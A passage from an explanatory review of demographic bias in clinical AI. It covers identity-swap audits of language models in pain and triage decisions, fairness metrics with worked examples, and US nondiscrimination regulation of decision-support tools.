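Councils allocate care by need. If summaries of two identical files describe a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but a woman as "independent" despite her limitations, a manager might deal with the man first. The woman might wait longer or get fewer hours of help. A visit in person should correct some of this, but the summary may determine how soon the visit happens and what the assessor expects to find. Rickman observed no care decisions, so the effect on services is an inference.

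The direction of the bias also complicates the link between the two harms. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, more often describing them as disabled or unable to cope. NLP research usually defines representational harm as showing a group in a less favourable light, and by that definition the harm fell on men. But women are the ones who might lose care where services depend on need, because the summaries showed them as managing well. The harm to women is easier to see as erasure, since the summaries play down what they suffer.

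### From experiments to patients

Two studies have looked for effects in real hospitals. *Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Brooks and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of hospital patients who had died or been moved to intensive care. MDedge reports that 8.2% of patients with a diagnostic error had stigmatizing language in their notes, compared with 4.1% of patients without an error, and that patients with such language in their notes still had about double the risk of error after adjustment for factors such as race.

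The wording may not have caused the errors. The error may have come first, since a patient whose illness doctors have missed will keep complaining, and staff may then call that patient difficult. A confusing illness could also lead to both the error and the wording. Brooks and colleagues were mainly studying diagnostic errors and had reviewers look for the language as a secondary aim. If the same reviewers judged both, finding an error may have made them read the notes more critically.

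*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) gives stronger causal evidence, though about a label rather than the wording of notes. Electronic records prominently display a category based on the patient's body mass index (BMI), which changes to "obese" at a fixed cutoff. Patients just above and just below the cutoff are almost the same weight and equally healthy, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the label. Singh found that hospital deaths rose at the cutoff and that patients just above it received less diagnostic effort.

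The BMI category works much like a classifier's flag, and staff seem to treat patients differently once it appears. Stigma is the most likely reason, but other hospital practices tied to the same cutoff, such as a rule about drug doses, could also explain the difference. Among the providers who stigmatized most, notes about patients just above the cutoff also contained more stigmatizing language. The label seems to have affected both the notes and the care, so the study can't show that the notes made care worse.

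Even if wording changes treatment, it may explain little of the average gap between groups. Beach and colleagues' data contained about 11 flagged notes for every 100 Black patients and 6 for every 100 White patients. Suppose each flagged note belonged to a different patient and weakened that patient's pain treatment by 0.6 points, as in the Johns Hopkins experiment. Average treatment would then be only 0.03 points weaker for Black patients than White patients, on a scale from 2 to 7. The true figure could be higher, because the flagged terms capture only some of the doubt in the notes, or lower, because the Johns Hopkins note was unusually harsh. The effect could still be serious for a patient with such a note.

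Experiments have shown that stigmatizing notes worsen trainees' opinions of an invented patient and, to a smaller degree, the treatment they choose for him. In other experiments, language models selected less intensive care when given such notes, and people followed biased instructions from a model. Only simulations have shown that models trained on notes carry past inequality into new recommendations. The claim that women receive less care when a summary plays down their needs is an inference. Nobody has yet measured how a stigmatizing sentence in a real chart affects the treatment of the patient it describes. A hospital could do so by rewording such sentences in a random half of its charts and comparing the care that followed.

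## Large language models given the same patient with a different identity

An identity-swap test changes only the patient's stated identity, keeps every clinical detail the same, and checks whether the output changes. The experiments on wording instead changed the note about the same patient. Rickman used identity swaps to compare care summaries, but most researchers use them to test decisions, such as how soon a doctor should see someone or which scan to order.

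### A patient with a kidney stone

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, include the case of a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side that spreads to the groin, which is typical of a kidney stone. The patient has vomited twice, cannot sit still and has blood in the urine. The test works as follows:

1. Tell the model that it is an emergency doctor. Ask it to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and to choose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong opioid.
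2. Describe the patient as a White man and record the answers. These are the reference.
3. Change "White man" to "Black woman", leave every other word alone, and record the answers again. Do the same for the other combinations of race and sex.
4. Repeat each version several times, because a model's answers vary at random.
5. Subtract the reference answers from those for each other identity, and average the differences over many cases.

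A second version of the test replaces the stated race and sex with a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, so bias that doesn't show up when race is stated might show up when the prompt gives only a name.

The model acts as a classifier here, although nobody trained it for this task. It normally continues a text one word at a time, so when the prompt allows only four answers, choosing the next words means choosing a category. Unlike the opioid screener, the model comes with no threshold for a hospital to adjust, but small changes to the prompt can shift its answers.

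### More psychiatric assessments, fewer scans

In the best-known test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, to nine models, including GPT-4o. The questions covered urgency, tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution.

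The models more often sent patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, these differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

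*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups. How much of that excess is due to identity depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what doctors thought necessary, a model that refers far too many patients of all kinds would show a large excess even if identity made little difference.

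A later study with a different baseline found a smaller effect. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used 100 invented patients with stomach or bowel complaints. Ten models, which the article does not name, answered four questions about 34 versions of each patient, one of which gave no identity. Compared with that version, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, 1.63 times as high for a Black unhoused patient and 1.49 times as high for a patient with a low income. If the models referred 20% of patients with no stated identity, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%. The researchers pooled the ten models' answers, so one or two models could account for much of the effect.

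### When more care is not a benefit

Ordering fewer scans for poorer patients with the same symptoms is an allocative harm to them only if they needed the extra scans. Suppose a model orders scans for 20 of 100 patients when the prompt gives them a high income, and for 10 of the same 100 when it gives them a low income. If all 20 need a scan, the low-income version leaves 10 without one. If only 10 do, the high-income version exposes 10 people to needless cost and, with CT, radiation. The comparison shows that income affected the decision, but working out who was worse off requires a medical judgement about each case.

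The extra psychiatric assessments are harder to classify. Mental health care is scarce, and by a simple count these patients receive more of it. A patient with untreated depression might welcome the referral, but one who came about stomach pain has to spend time and perhaps money on an appointment, answer intrusive questions, and accept an entry in the record that later doctors will read. Those doctors may attribute the pain to the patient's mental state and stop looking for a physical cause. In Paulus and Kent's terms, the same referral can be positively polar for one patient and negatively polar for another. None of these studies measured such burdens, so their size is unknown.

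If a referral replaces a test the patient needs, the patient is denied care, which is an ordinary allocative harm. Levartovsky and colleagues could not check for this because they asked the models each of the four questions in a separate request. A model might have recommended both an endoscopy and a psychiatrist, or only the psychiatrist. If the referral is added to the patient's other care, nothing has been denied, and the referral is an allocative harm only if the term also covers burdens that fall unfairly on one group. That extension seems reasonable, since dividing goods fairly would mean little if one group bore all the burdens.

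The referrals may also be a representational harm. A single recommendation that a transgender patient see a psychiatrist does not show whether her identity was the reason. But if a swap test adds only the word "transgender" and the referral rate rises, the identity must have influenced the answers. The model has then in effect treated being transgender as a sign of mental illness. A doctor who read hundreds of these recommendations might come to share that assumption, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

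Recommending a service more often for one group can also be a way of refusing to treat that group. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Baichuan2-turbo and a small version of Baidu's Ernie. The models suggested referral to another hospital more often for patients who belonged to an ethnic minority, had no insurance or had a low income. The researchers interpret this as a possible refusal to treat, although a referral can also give access to a better-equipped hospital. The same models judged patients with insurance, more education or a higher income to have healthier relationships with other people. That judgement does not allocate a service, so any harm from it is representational.

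### Priority in the emergency department

American emergency departments usually sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, asked seven models to assign a level to real patients from a public hospital database. They gave each patient 12 identities, combining two sexes with six racial groups, making 2,280 versions in all. The table gives the average level for four of the identities.

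| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

The widest gaps favoured groups that often receive worse care. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38, which was 0.66 of a level more urgent than White men. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced this gap to 0.23. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race or sex, and White men had the lowest priority in only three of the seven models, tied with Asian men in one of them. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that every model was biased and that White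 men consistently came last.

Higher priority clearly benefits the patient who gets it, but in a crowded department it makes someone else wait. If a White man with a heart attack waits longer because of his race, he suffers an allocative harm. It is much harder to argue that White men as a group lose standing, so this may be a case of allocative harm without representational harm. The extra priority is difficult to defend as compensation for the undertreatment of other groups, because the model was given no evidence that anyone had underestimated the patient it prioritized, and the next patient in the queue, who might be sicker, would wait longer.

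The direction also varies between studies. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest tendency to give women too low a priority. The main test changed the patient's first name along with the gender, so the researchers ran further versions on these two models to separate the effects.

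### Models told to ignore identity

One remedy is to tell the model to disregard who the patient is. Omar and colleagues tried prompting with GPT-4o, and it reduced the bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF CODEX. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, with every prompt listing race, language, insurance, housing and other background facts as invalid grounds for a decision. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5, four of Google's medical model MedGemma, MedLLaMA2, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two sizes. The researchers added one such fact at a time to the records of 352 children.

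The instruction often failed. Adding the child's race or language changed the larger GPT-OSS model's answer 53% of the time. Its answers never varied when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, so random variation does not explain the changes. The rate was 19% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and under 5% for a copy the researchers had trained on triage cases. The trained copy did respond to other added information, moving every case to a more urgent level when the researchers wrote that the child was having a seizure.

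Much of the change, however, came from adding any extra line. The untrained Qwen model changed 16% of its answers when the line said the child was White and 19% when it said the child was Black. An auditor who compared only the Black version with the unlabeled version would attribute the whole 19% to race. The direction of the changes is more informative, and the table shows how often this model moved a child to a less or more urgent level than it had chosen without the added line.

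| Added fact | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14% | 5% |
| Needs an interpreter | 9% | 17% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14% | 2% |
| Low-income area | 3% | 9% |
| Stable housing | 18% | 1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 3% | 16% |

This model gave higher priority to less advantaged children, and several models in the adult triage study did the same for adults. But low-income patients in Omar and colleagues' study got fewer scans, so a group given higher priority will not necessarily get more tests.

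### Newer models and null results

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that gender and racial bias were particularly common. Some newer results differ. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on six cases of their own and 50 that clinicians had written for an earlier study. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. None of 1,386 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, whether the prompt stated the identity or only implied it with a name.

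A null result can mean that a study was too small, so Young and Matthews also calculated which differences their data could rule out. For pain ratings, they ruled out any difference of more than one point on the ten-point scale. On the clinicians' cases, they ruled out differences of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker because in their first set of tests, on four small open models, they could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

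The recommended opioid dose depended far more on the choice of model than on the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. The clinician who wrote the cases recommended the lower dose in all 50, so a higher dose did not mean better care.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, including Omar, (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a service that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They found no significant effect of race or sex in 960 answers, but the study was too small to rule one out. The service underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them.

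The service could also treat patients equally and still advise them poorly. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone to hospital at once. Those answers covered only severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the service did recognise textbook emergencies such as stroke.

In dentistry, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports effects that are statistically significant but tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. An audit with 25,380 assessments can detect differences too small to matter to patients.

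These results suggest that the effects of stated race and sex have shrunk in newer models, at least for pain and triage. They are less reassuring about poverty and homelessness, which most of the newer tests did not vary. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. They also did not test the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

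### How often answers change by themselves

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, and a test that swaps the patient's identity will count this variation as bias if it doesn't account for it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

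They also worked out how this noise combines with a real effect. Suppose a model recommends a psychiatric assessment with probability *p* for one identity and *q* for another. The chance that one answer for each identity will disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets is the noise, which is the average rate at which two answers about the same identity disagree. Only the last term comes from the effect of identity. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, the noise is 25% and the effect adds 1 point, for a total of 26%. The share of changed answers hardly rises, even though the second group is referred twice as often. Because this share can be high without any bias and close to the noise when the bias is large, researchers need to count how often the answer moves in each direction.

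*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, MedGemma 27B, OpenBioLLM 8B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek R1 on 150 medical exam questions. Its main result is that adding a sentence with the patient's race and sex changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. However, the models ran at a setting that makes answers vary, and the paper does not report how many would have changed without the added sentence, which undermines the result.

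The added sentence also made some questions absurd. In one, a 45-year-old White man "presents with" a 25-year-old woman who has double vision. The paper's rates for the six models average 36%, but the average should be 20.3% because each model answered the same number of questions. The study shows that these models are easily affected by added text, but it provides little evidence about whether they are biased against anyone.

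Random variation is a weaker objection to the studies by Omar and colleagues and by Levartovsky and colleagues, because they compared how often each group received a recommendation, and random changes in both directions largely cancel out over many cases. Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues.

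### Relevant identities and written cases

Some changes in the answer are medically appropriate. A doctor might order a pregnancy test before a CT scan for a 38-year-old woman with pain in her side, but not for a man. Aljohani and colleagues therefore analysed facts such as recent hospital stays separately from race and income. When they added concerns about a child's safety at home, the untrained Qwen model raised the urgency in 33% of cases. This went against the instruction in the prompt, but many doctors would want to see that child sooner.

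The same defence could be made for some of the mental health referrals. If depression is more common among people without housing, a doctor has some reason to ask about it. But a higher average risk is a better reason to ask about depression, which a clinic could do with every patient, than to give someone with a bowel complaint a psychiatric referral. The doctors' judgements in Omar and colleagues' study also did not support differences as large as those the models showed.

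Written cases are tidier than real ones. ChatGPT drafted the cases for the gastroenterology study, and two specialists reviewed them. Young and Matthews wrote their six cases with Claude's help, without review by a clinician. Researchers accept the tidiness because written cases let them hold the illness constant. Among real patients, health varies with income and race, so a difference in how often groups get scans might reflect a difference in need. Tidier cases can also show less bias. When Aljohani and colleagues replaced the children's records with textbook cases, the share of the larger GPT-OSS model's answers that changed with race or language fell from 53% to 26%.

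A more serious limit is that a swap changes only a label or a name. Real notes about two groups may also differ in what staff asked and recorded. A model could pass every swap test and still miss more illness in the group with less detailed notes.

Doctors can also overrule a model's answer before it affects care, and in the crisis-line experiment people largely ignored a model that only flagged a risk. Doctors have biases too. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller. A model that treated women and men alike could narrow that gap if doctors followed its advice. But people who use ChatGPT Health at home have no doctor to overrule a bad answer, and they may describe their symptoms less completely than a written case does.

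## How a fairness evaluation decides which harm it measures

Researchers often study a language system because it might deny people resources or opportunities, but then measure a different harm. Blodgett and colleagues documented this mismatch in their 2020 survey by sorting 146 papers twice, once by the harms that motivated each paper and once by the harms its technique could measure or reduce. A paper could fall into several categories.

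| | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between output and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Allocative techniques are scarce partly because 54 of the papers studied embeddings, which feed other programs and don't allocate anything themselves. The count also depends on the survey's categories. Blodgett and colleagues classified differences in performance between groups as "other representational harm", so they would have put an audit of missed opioid cases there too. But even moving every technique in that category would raise the allocative count to 47 at most.

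Later reviews of clinical models find that most studies do not test fairness. Only 5 of the 201 studies in the review of mental health prediction mentioned fairness between groups, and the 2026 review of substance use screening found such evaluations uncommon. Clinical teams that do test fairness can have the reverse of the mismatch in NLP. For example, the opioid screener's developers counted errors by race but warned about stigma without measuring it.

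### Measures and the harms they can reveal

Each fairness measure compares some quantity between groups. Detecting a harm also requires an assumption about how that quantity relates to what happens to patients.

| Measure | Harm it can reveal | Assumption that links it to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Allocative: one group gets less of whatever follows a flag | The groups need the service equally often |
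| Recall gap | Allocative: more of one group's ill patients go without | The label records true need, and missed patients get no help by another route |
| False positive gap | Allocative if a flag brings a burden, representational if it lowers the group's standing | Staff act on the flag, or read it and believe it |
| Calibration | Allocative: patients with the same score have different needs | Staff decide by the score, and the outcome used to check it reflects need |
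| Net benefit | Allocative: one group gains less from the classifier | A mistaken flag costs patients in each group the same |
| Association score | Representational: a model ties a group to an illness or trait | The association reaches readers, or shapes an output that does |
| Identity-swap change | Either, depending on the output | The identity has no medical bearing on the case |
| Human rating of text | Mainly representational: the text stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group | The raters recognise what members of the group would object to |

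The assumptions fail often enough to matter. The care-management program was almost perfectly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, so an auditor who used cost as the outcome would have passed it.

### One classifier, three results

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to find patients with depression, and every patient it flags gets an appointment with a counsellor. The invented figures below are for two groups of 1,000 patients each. Depression is twice as common in Group B as in Group A.

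| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 100 | 200 |
| Depressed, flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |

The classifier favours Group B when judged by demographic parity, because members of Group B get 50% more appointments than members of Group A. It favours Group A when judged by recall, because depressed patients in Group B are twice as likely to go without an appointment. It treats the groups equally when judged by precision, because two in three appointments in each group go to a depressed person.

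If the flag is the only way to see a counsellor, recall comes closest to measuring the allocative harm, which is that 80 depressed people in Group B miss an appointment, compared with 20 in Group A. Parity indicates the wrong direction of harm here because the groups differ in need. Precision is more useful to a manager who wants to know whether the counsellors' time is used well, but it excludes the depressed people the classifier missed.

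Net benefit combines the two kinds of error. It subtracts the mistaken flags from the cases found, after multiplying them by a weight *w* for how bad a mistaken flag is compared with a missed case:

net benefit = (cases found − *w* × mistaken flags) / number of patients

A clinic willing to accept four mistaken flags for each case found would set *w* at 0.25. The net benefit is then 70 cases per 1,000 patients in Group A and 105 in Group B. It is higher in Group B because more patients there were ill. As a share of what a perfect classifier could achieve, however, the net benefit is 70% in Group A and about 53% in Group B.

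Representational harm could also enter an otherwise allocative calculation through the weight. If staff already suspect members of Group B of some failing, a mistaken label may harm them more. In this example, a mistaken flag would have to be about 3.3 times as harmful in Group B as in Group A for the two net benefits to be equal. Nobody has measured that ratio for any of the labels in the cases above, and an evaluator who uses one weight for everyone assumes it is 1.

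### Why a truthful score produces unequal errors

A better classifier would remove some of these disagreements. But when one group is ill more often than the other, only a perfect classifier can be calibrated and also have equal error rates in both groups. The next hypothetical classifier gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 60%. In both groups, exactly 10% of patients with the lower score are ill, and exactly 60% of those with the higher score are. Staff flag everyone with a score of 60%.

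| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, out of 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Patients with a 60% score | 200, of whom 120 are ill | 400, of whom 240 are ill |
| Patients with a 10% score | 800, of whom 80 are ill | 600, of whom 60 are ill |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 23% |

The score matches every patient's risk, yet the classifier misses a larger share of the ill in Group A and wrongly flags a larger share of the well in Group B. This follows from the same arithmetic that underlies the COMPAS dispute. If the error rates were equal, a flag would be correct more often in the group with more illness, so a 60% score could not mean a 60% chance of illness in both groups.

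The clinic can still equalise one of the two, such as recall. It could flag only 300 of the 400 patients in Group B with a 60% score, which would lower recall there to 60%. But the other 100 would then go unflagged while patients in Group A at the same risk are flagged, and the false positive rate in Group B would still be 17%. Or it could raise recall in Group A to 80% by flagging half of the patients with a 10% score, which would find 40 more cases but add 360 mistaken flags.

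Which property to give up depends on how the output is used. A doctor who weighs the score against other facts needs a given score to mean the same thing for every patient. If the flag alone determines who receives a service, the error rates describe access to it more directly.

The false positive rate in Group B matters for representational harm. With a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with more illness will usually have a larger share of its healthy members wrongly labelled, even without prejudice in the notes or the model. If the label is "possible opioid misuse", a calibrated score can therefore place more false suspicion on one group than on another.

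### mFARM and the naming of a score shift

Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) object in *mFARM* to relying on any single measure and propose a score built from five. They used records from a Boston hospital to ask language models two yes-or-no questions: whether an emergency patient needs immediate intervention, and whether an inpatient should get an opioid painkiller. Each case had 13 versions. One gave no race or gender, and the other 12 combined each of four racial groups with male, female or intersex. For each version, they recorded the probability the model gave to "yes".

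The five measures compare these probabilities, and the researchers assign each to a kind of harm:

- Mean difference, which they call allocational harm, looks for a consistent rise or fall in one group's probabilities.
- Absolute deviation and variance heterogeneity, which they call stability harm, ask whether some groups' probabilities stray further from the version with no identity, or are more spread out.
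- A comparison of the whole distribution of probabilities, and a check on whether identity matters more when the model is more confident, make up what they call latent harm.

mFARM first tests each measure for statistically significant differences. If there are none, the model scores 1 on that measure. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus the average size of the significant differences. The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five scores, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

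A shift in scores, which the first measure counts as allocational harm, is better described as a risk of allocative harm, because no one has yet allocated anything. Suppose a model outputs "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.5, and describing the patient as a Hispanic woman lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.65. The answer is still "yes", so her care stays the same. Adappanavar and colleagues argue that even small, systematic shifts can lead to large disparities later. That is true in some settings. If a hospital ranks patients by score and has ten beds, a small shift can move someone from tenth place to eleventh. The answer can also change without any ranking. In one of their examples, a model output "yes" to immediate intervention for a 78-year-old White man with dizziness and a numb left arm, and "no" when the same patient was a Hispanic woman. The size of the risk depends on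 how many patients have scores close to the point of decision.

Despite its name, the mean difference measure counts how often scores move and ignores how far. Its effect size is the number of patients whose probability rose minus the number whose probability fell, divided by the total number of patients. If a stated identity lowered all 1,000 patients' probabilities from 0.70 to 0.69, the effect size would be the largest possible, though no answer would change. If it lowered 100 patients' probabilities from 0.90 to 0.10 and left the rest alone, those 100 patients would lose the intervention, but the effect size would be only a tenth as large.

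In published results, the model BioMistral, after extra training, scored 0.96 out of 1 on demographic parity for the opioid question, but 0.51 on mean difference and 0.67 on mFARM overall. The most likely explanation is that its probabilities changed often but its answers rarely did. The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. For emergency patients, BioMistral scored highest on demographic parity (0.95), but BioLlama scored highest on mFARM (0.88).

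Adappanavar and colleagues defend the extra measures with an invented example. Four patients in one group have probabilities close to 0.70, while four identical patients in another have 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. The averages are equal, so they conclude that demographic parity would not detect a problem. But demographic parity usually compares decisions rather than average probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in the first group gets a "yes" and at least one person in the second does not, so the usual parity check would have detected the problem.

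They also describe the comparison of distributions as a test of "representational fairness", which could prevent harm from a model's stereotyped understanding of a group. But all five measures are calculated from the same number, the probability of "yes". A stereotype may cause the shape of its distribution to differ between groups, but the distribution does not appear in a patient's chart, and its shape does not show what the model would write about the patient.

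Two other parts of the study are more persuasive. Several untrained models gave nearly the same answer to every case, and a model that answers "yes" for everyone has equal recall and equal false positive rates in every group. The study therefore also reports a score that combines fairness with accuracy, on which such a model cannot do well. It also varied how much information the models received. Mistral's mFARM score for emergency patients was 0.92 with full notes but 0.29 with only the patient's age and main complaint. A model could therefore pass an evaluation on complete notes and then be used at a hospital's front desk, where the patient's identity may be among the few facts it has.

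### Asking people to judge the text

A yes-or-no probability doesn't capture the wording of an answer, where many representational harms occur. In 2024, Pfohl and colleagues published EquityMedQA in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*. It consists of seven sets of medical questions, many of them written to provoke biased replies. The researchers put the questions to Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, and asked physicians, specialists in health equity and members of the public to read and rate its answers.

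Raters looked for several faults, including stereotypes, inaccuracy for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced premise in the question. For example, an answer that explains why one race feels less pain leaves a false premise unchallenged. Raters also judged whether an answer might withhold opportunities, resources or information from some groups, so the ratings cover both allocative and representational harm in principle. They also compared pairs of answers to questions that differed only in the identity they mentioned.

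Having raters judge answers for bias measures representational harm about as directly as an evaluation can, because the raters react to the same text a patient or doctor would see. It is a weaker measure of allocative harm, because a rater can judge that an answer leaves out a treatment, but not whether the patient would have gone without it. The questions were also chosen to be difficult, so the share of biased answers does not estimate how often ordinary users would see one. Different kinds of rater reported bias at different rates, so an evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts.

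Published tools may not help much with that decision. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language-model systems for these harms, mostly at technology companies. All 12 had rejected at least one public dataset, metric or tool because they doubted it measured what they wanted or because it did not suit their system. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Half worried that developers might have trained their models on public test sets.

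Interviewees also struggled to interpret results. One described getting a number and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" It is not obvious how to translate the association scores in *Hurtful Words* into patients missed, as one can with a 15-point recall gap. Some interviewees gave low priority to harms they had no plan for reducing, and some said their employers rewarded measuring representational harm less than measuring unequal quality of service.

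The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 other practitioners and got one interview, and they think people who had run into trouble were more likely to take part. The interviewees worked on products such as chatbots and search engines, not hospital software. But one interviewee could not send customers' data to outside tools for security reasons, and that obstacle would be at least as serious in a hospital.

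### What pulls evaluators towards one harm

Evaluators usually measure whichever harm they have the data for. Measuring recall requires knowing the true condition of every patient, including those the classifier did not flag. Rush's questionnaires let its researchers count missed cases, while researchers in Cincinnati could only compare scores. Measuring stigmatizing language requires a different kind of label, which someone must produce by reading and judging thousands of sentences.

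Evaluators also need to know which group each patient belongs to. Hospitals often record gender identity badly, and the Twitter study of depression had to infer users' race from their words. An identity-swap test avoids the problem because the researcher writes the identity into the prompt. That convenience probably explains some of the test's popularity, even though the test measures only how a model responds to an identity label.

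Crawford's point that allocation is easier to measure than attitudes also applies in hospitals. Hospitals record the date of each referral, but a doctor's lower opinion of a patient goes unrecorded unless a researcher asks about it. Association scores are easy to compute, but they measure associations in the model, not how people regard the patients.

The law also influences which harm an evaluation measures. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A regulation under it, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), applies the ban to tools that staff use in making clinical decisions. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition covers automated and non-automated tools, including those that assess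 health, recommend care or determine eligibility. An opioid screener would fall within this definition, but a program that only audits old notes for stigmatizing language probably would not.

Under the regulation, a hospital must not discriminate through such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that much will depend on how much effort counts as reasonable.

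The duty to identify tools starts with their inputs, so it suits a formula with a field for race better than a program that reads notes. The care-management program did not use race, so race would not have brought it under that duty, although the general ban would still have applied. Clinical text is harder to classify because models could often infer patients' race from nurses' notes after researchers had deleted every mention of it, and the regulation leaves open whether such notes are an input that "measures" race.

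The regulation also applies more easily to allocative harm than to representational harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), the wider rule prohibits denying patients benefits, excluding them or treating them differently because of a protected characteristic. A missed referral can be a denied benefit, and a demeaning label might count as different treatment. But a patient would have to connect the label to her race or sex, and neither appears in an individual flag.

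Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. As the date approached, the American College of Radiology reported that the federal health department, HHS, had changed its priorities, reorganised and removed several online compliance resources. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the Federal Register notice of that decision (2026), the affected provisions do not include the section on decision support tools, and the other provisions remain in force. But a transgender patient whom a classifier serves badly now has much less legal protection, because the court also declared that HHS had no authority to read the statute as covering gender identity.

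A second change came in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS therefore no longer treats a recall gap between Black and White patients as a Title VI violation in itself, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so the Section 1557 regulation stands. It is less certain whether that regulation still covers unintended racial gaps, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI.

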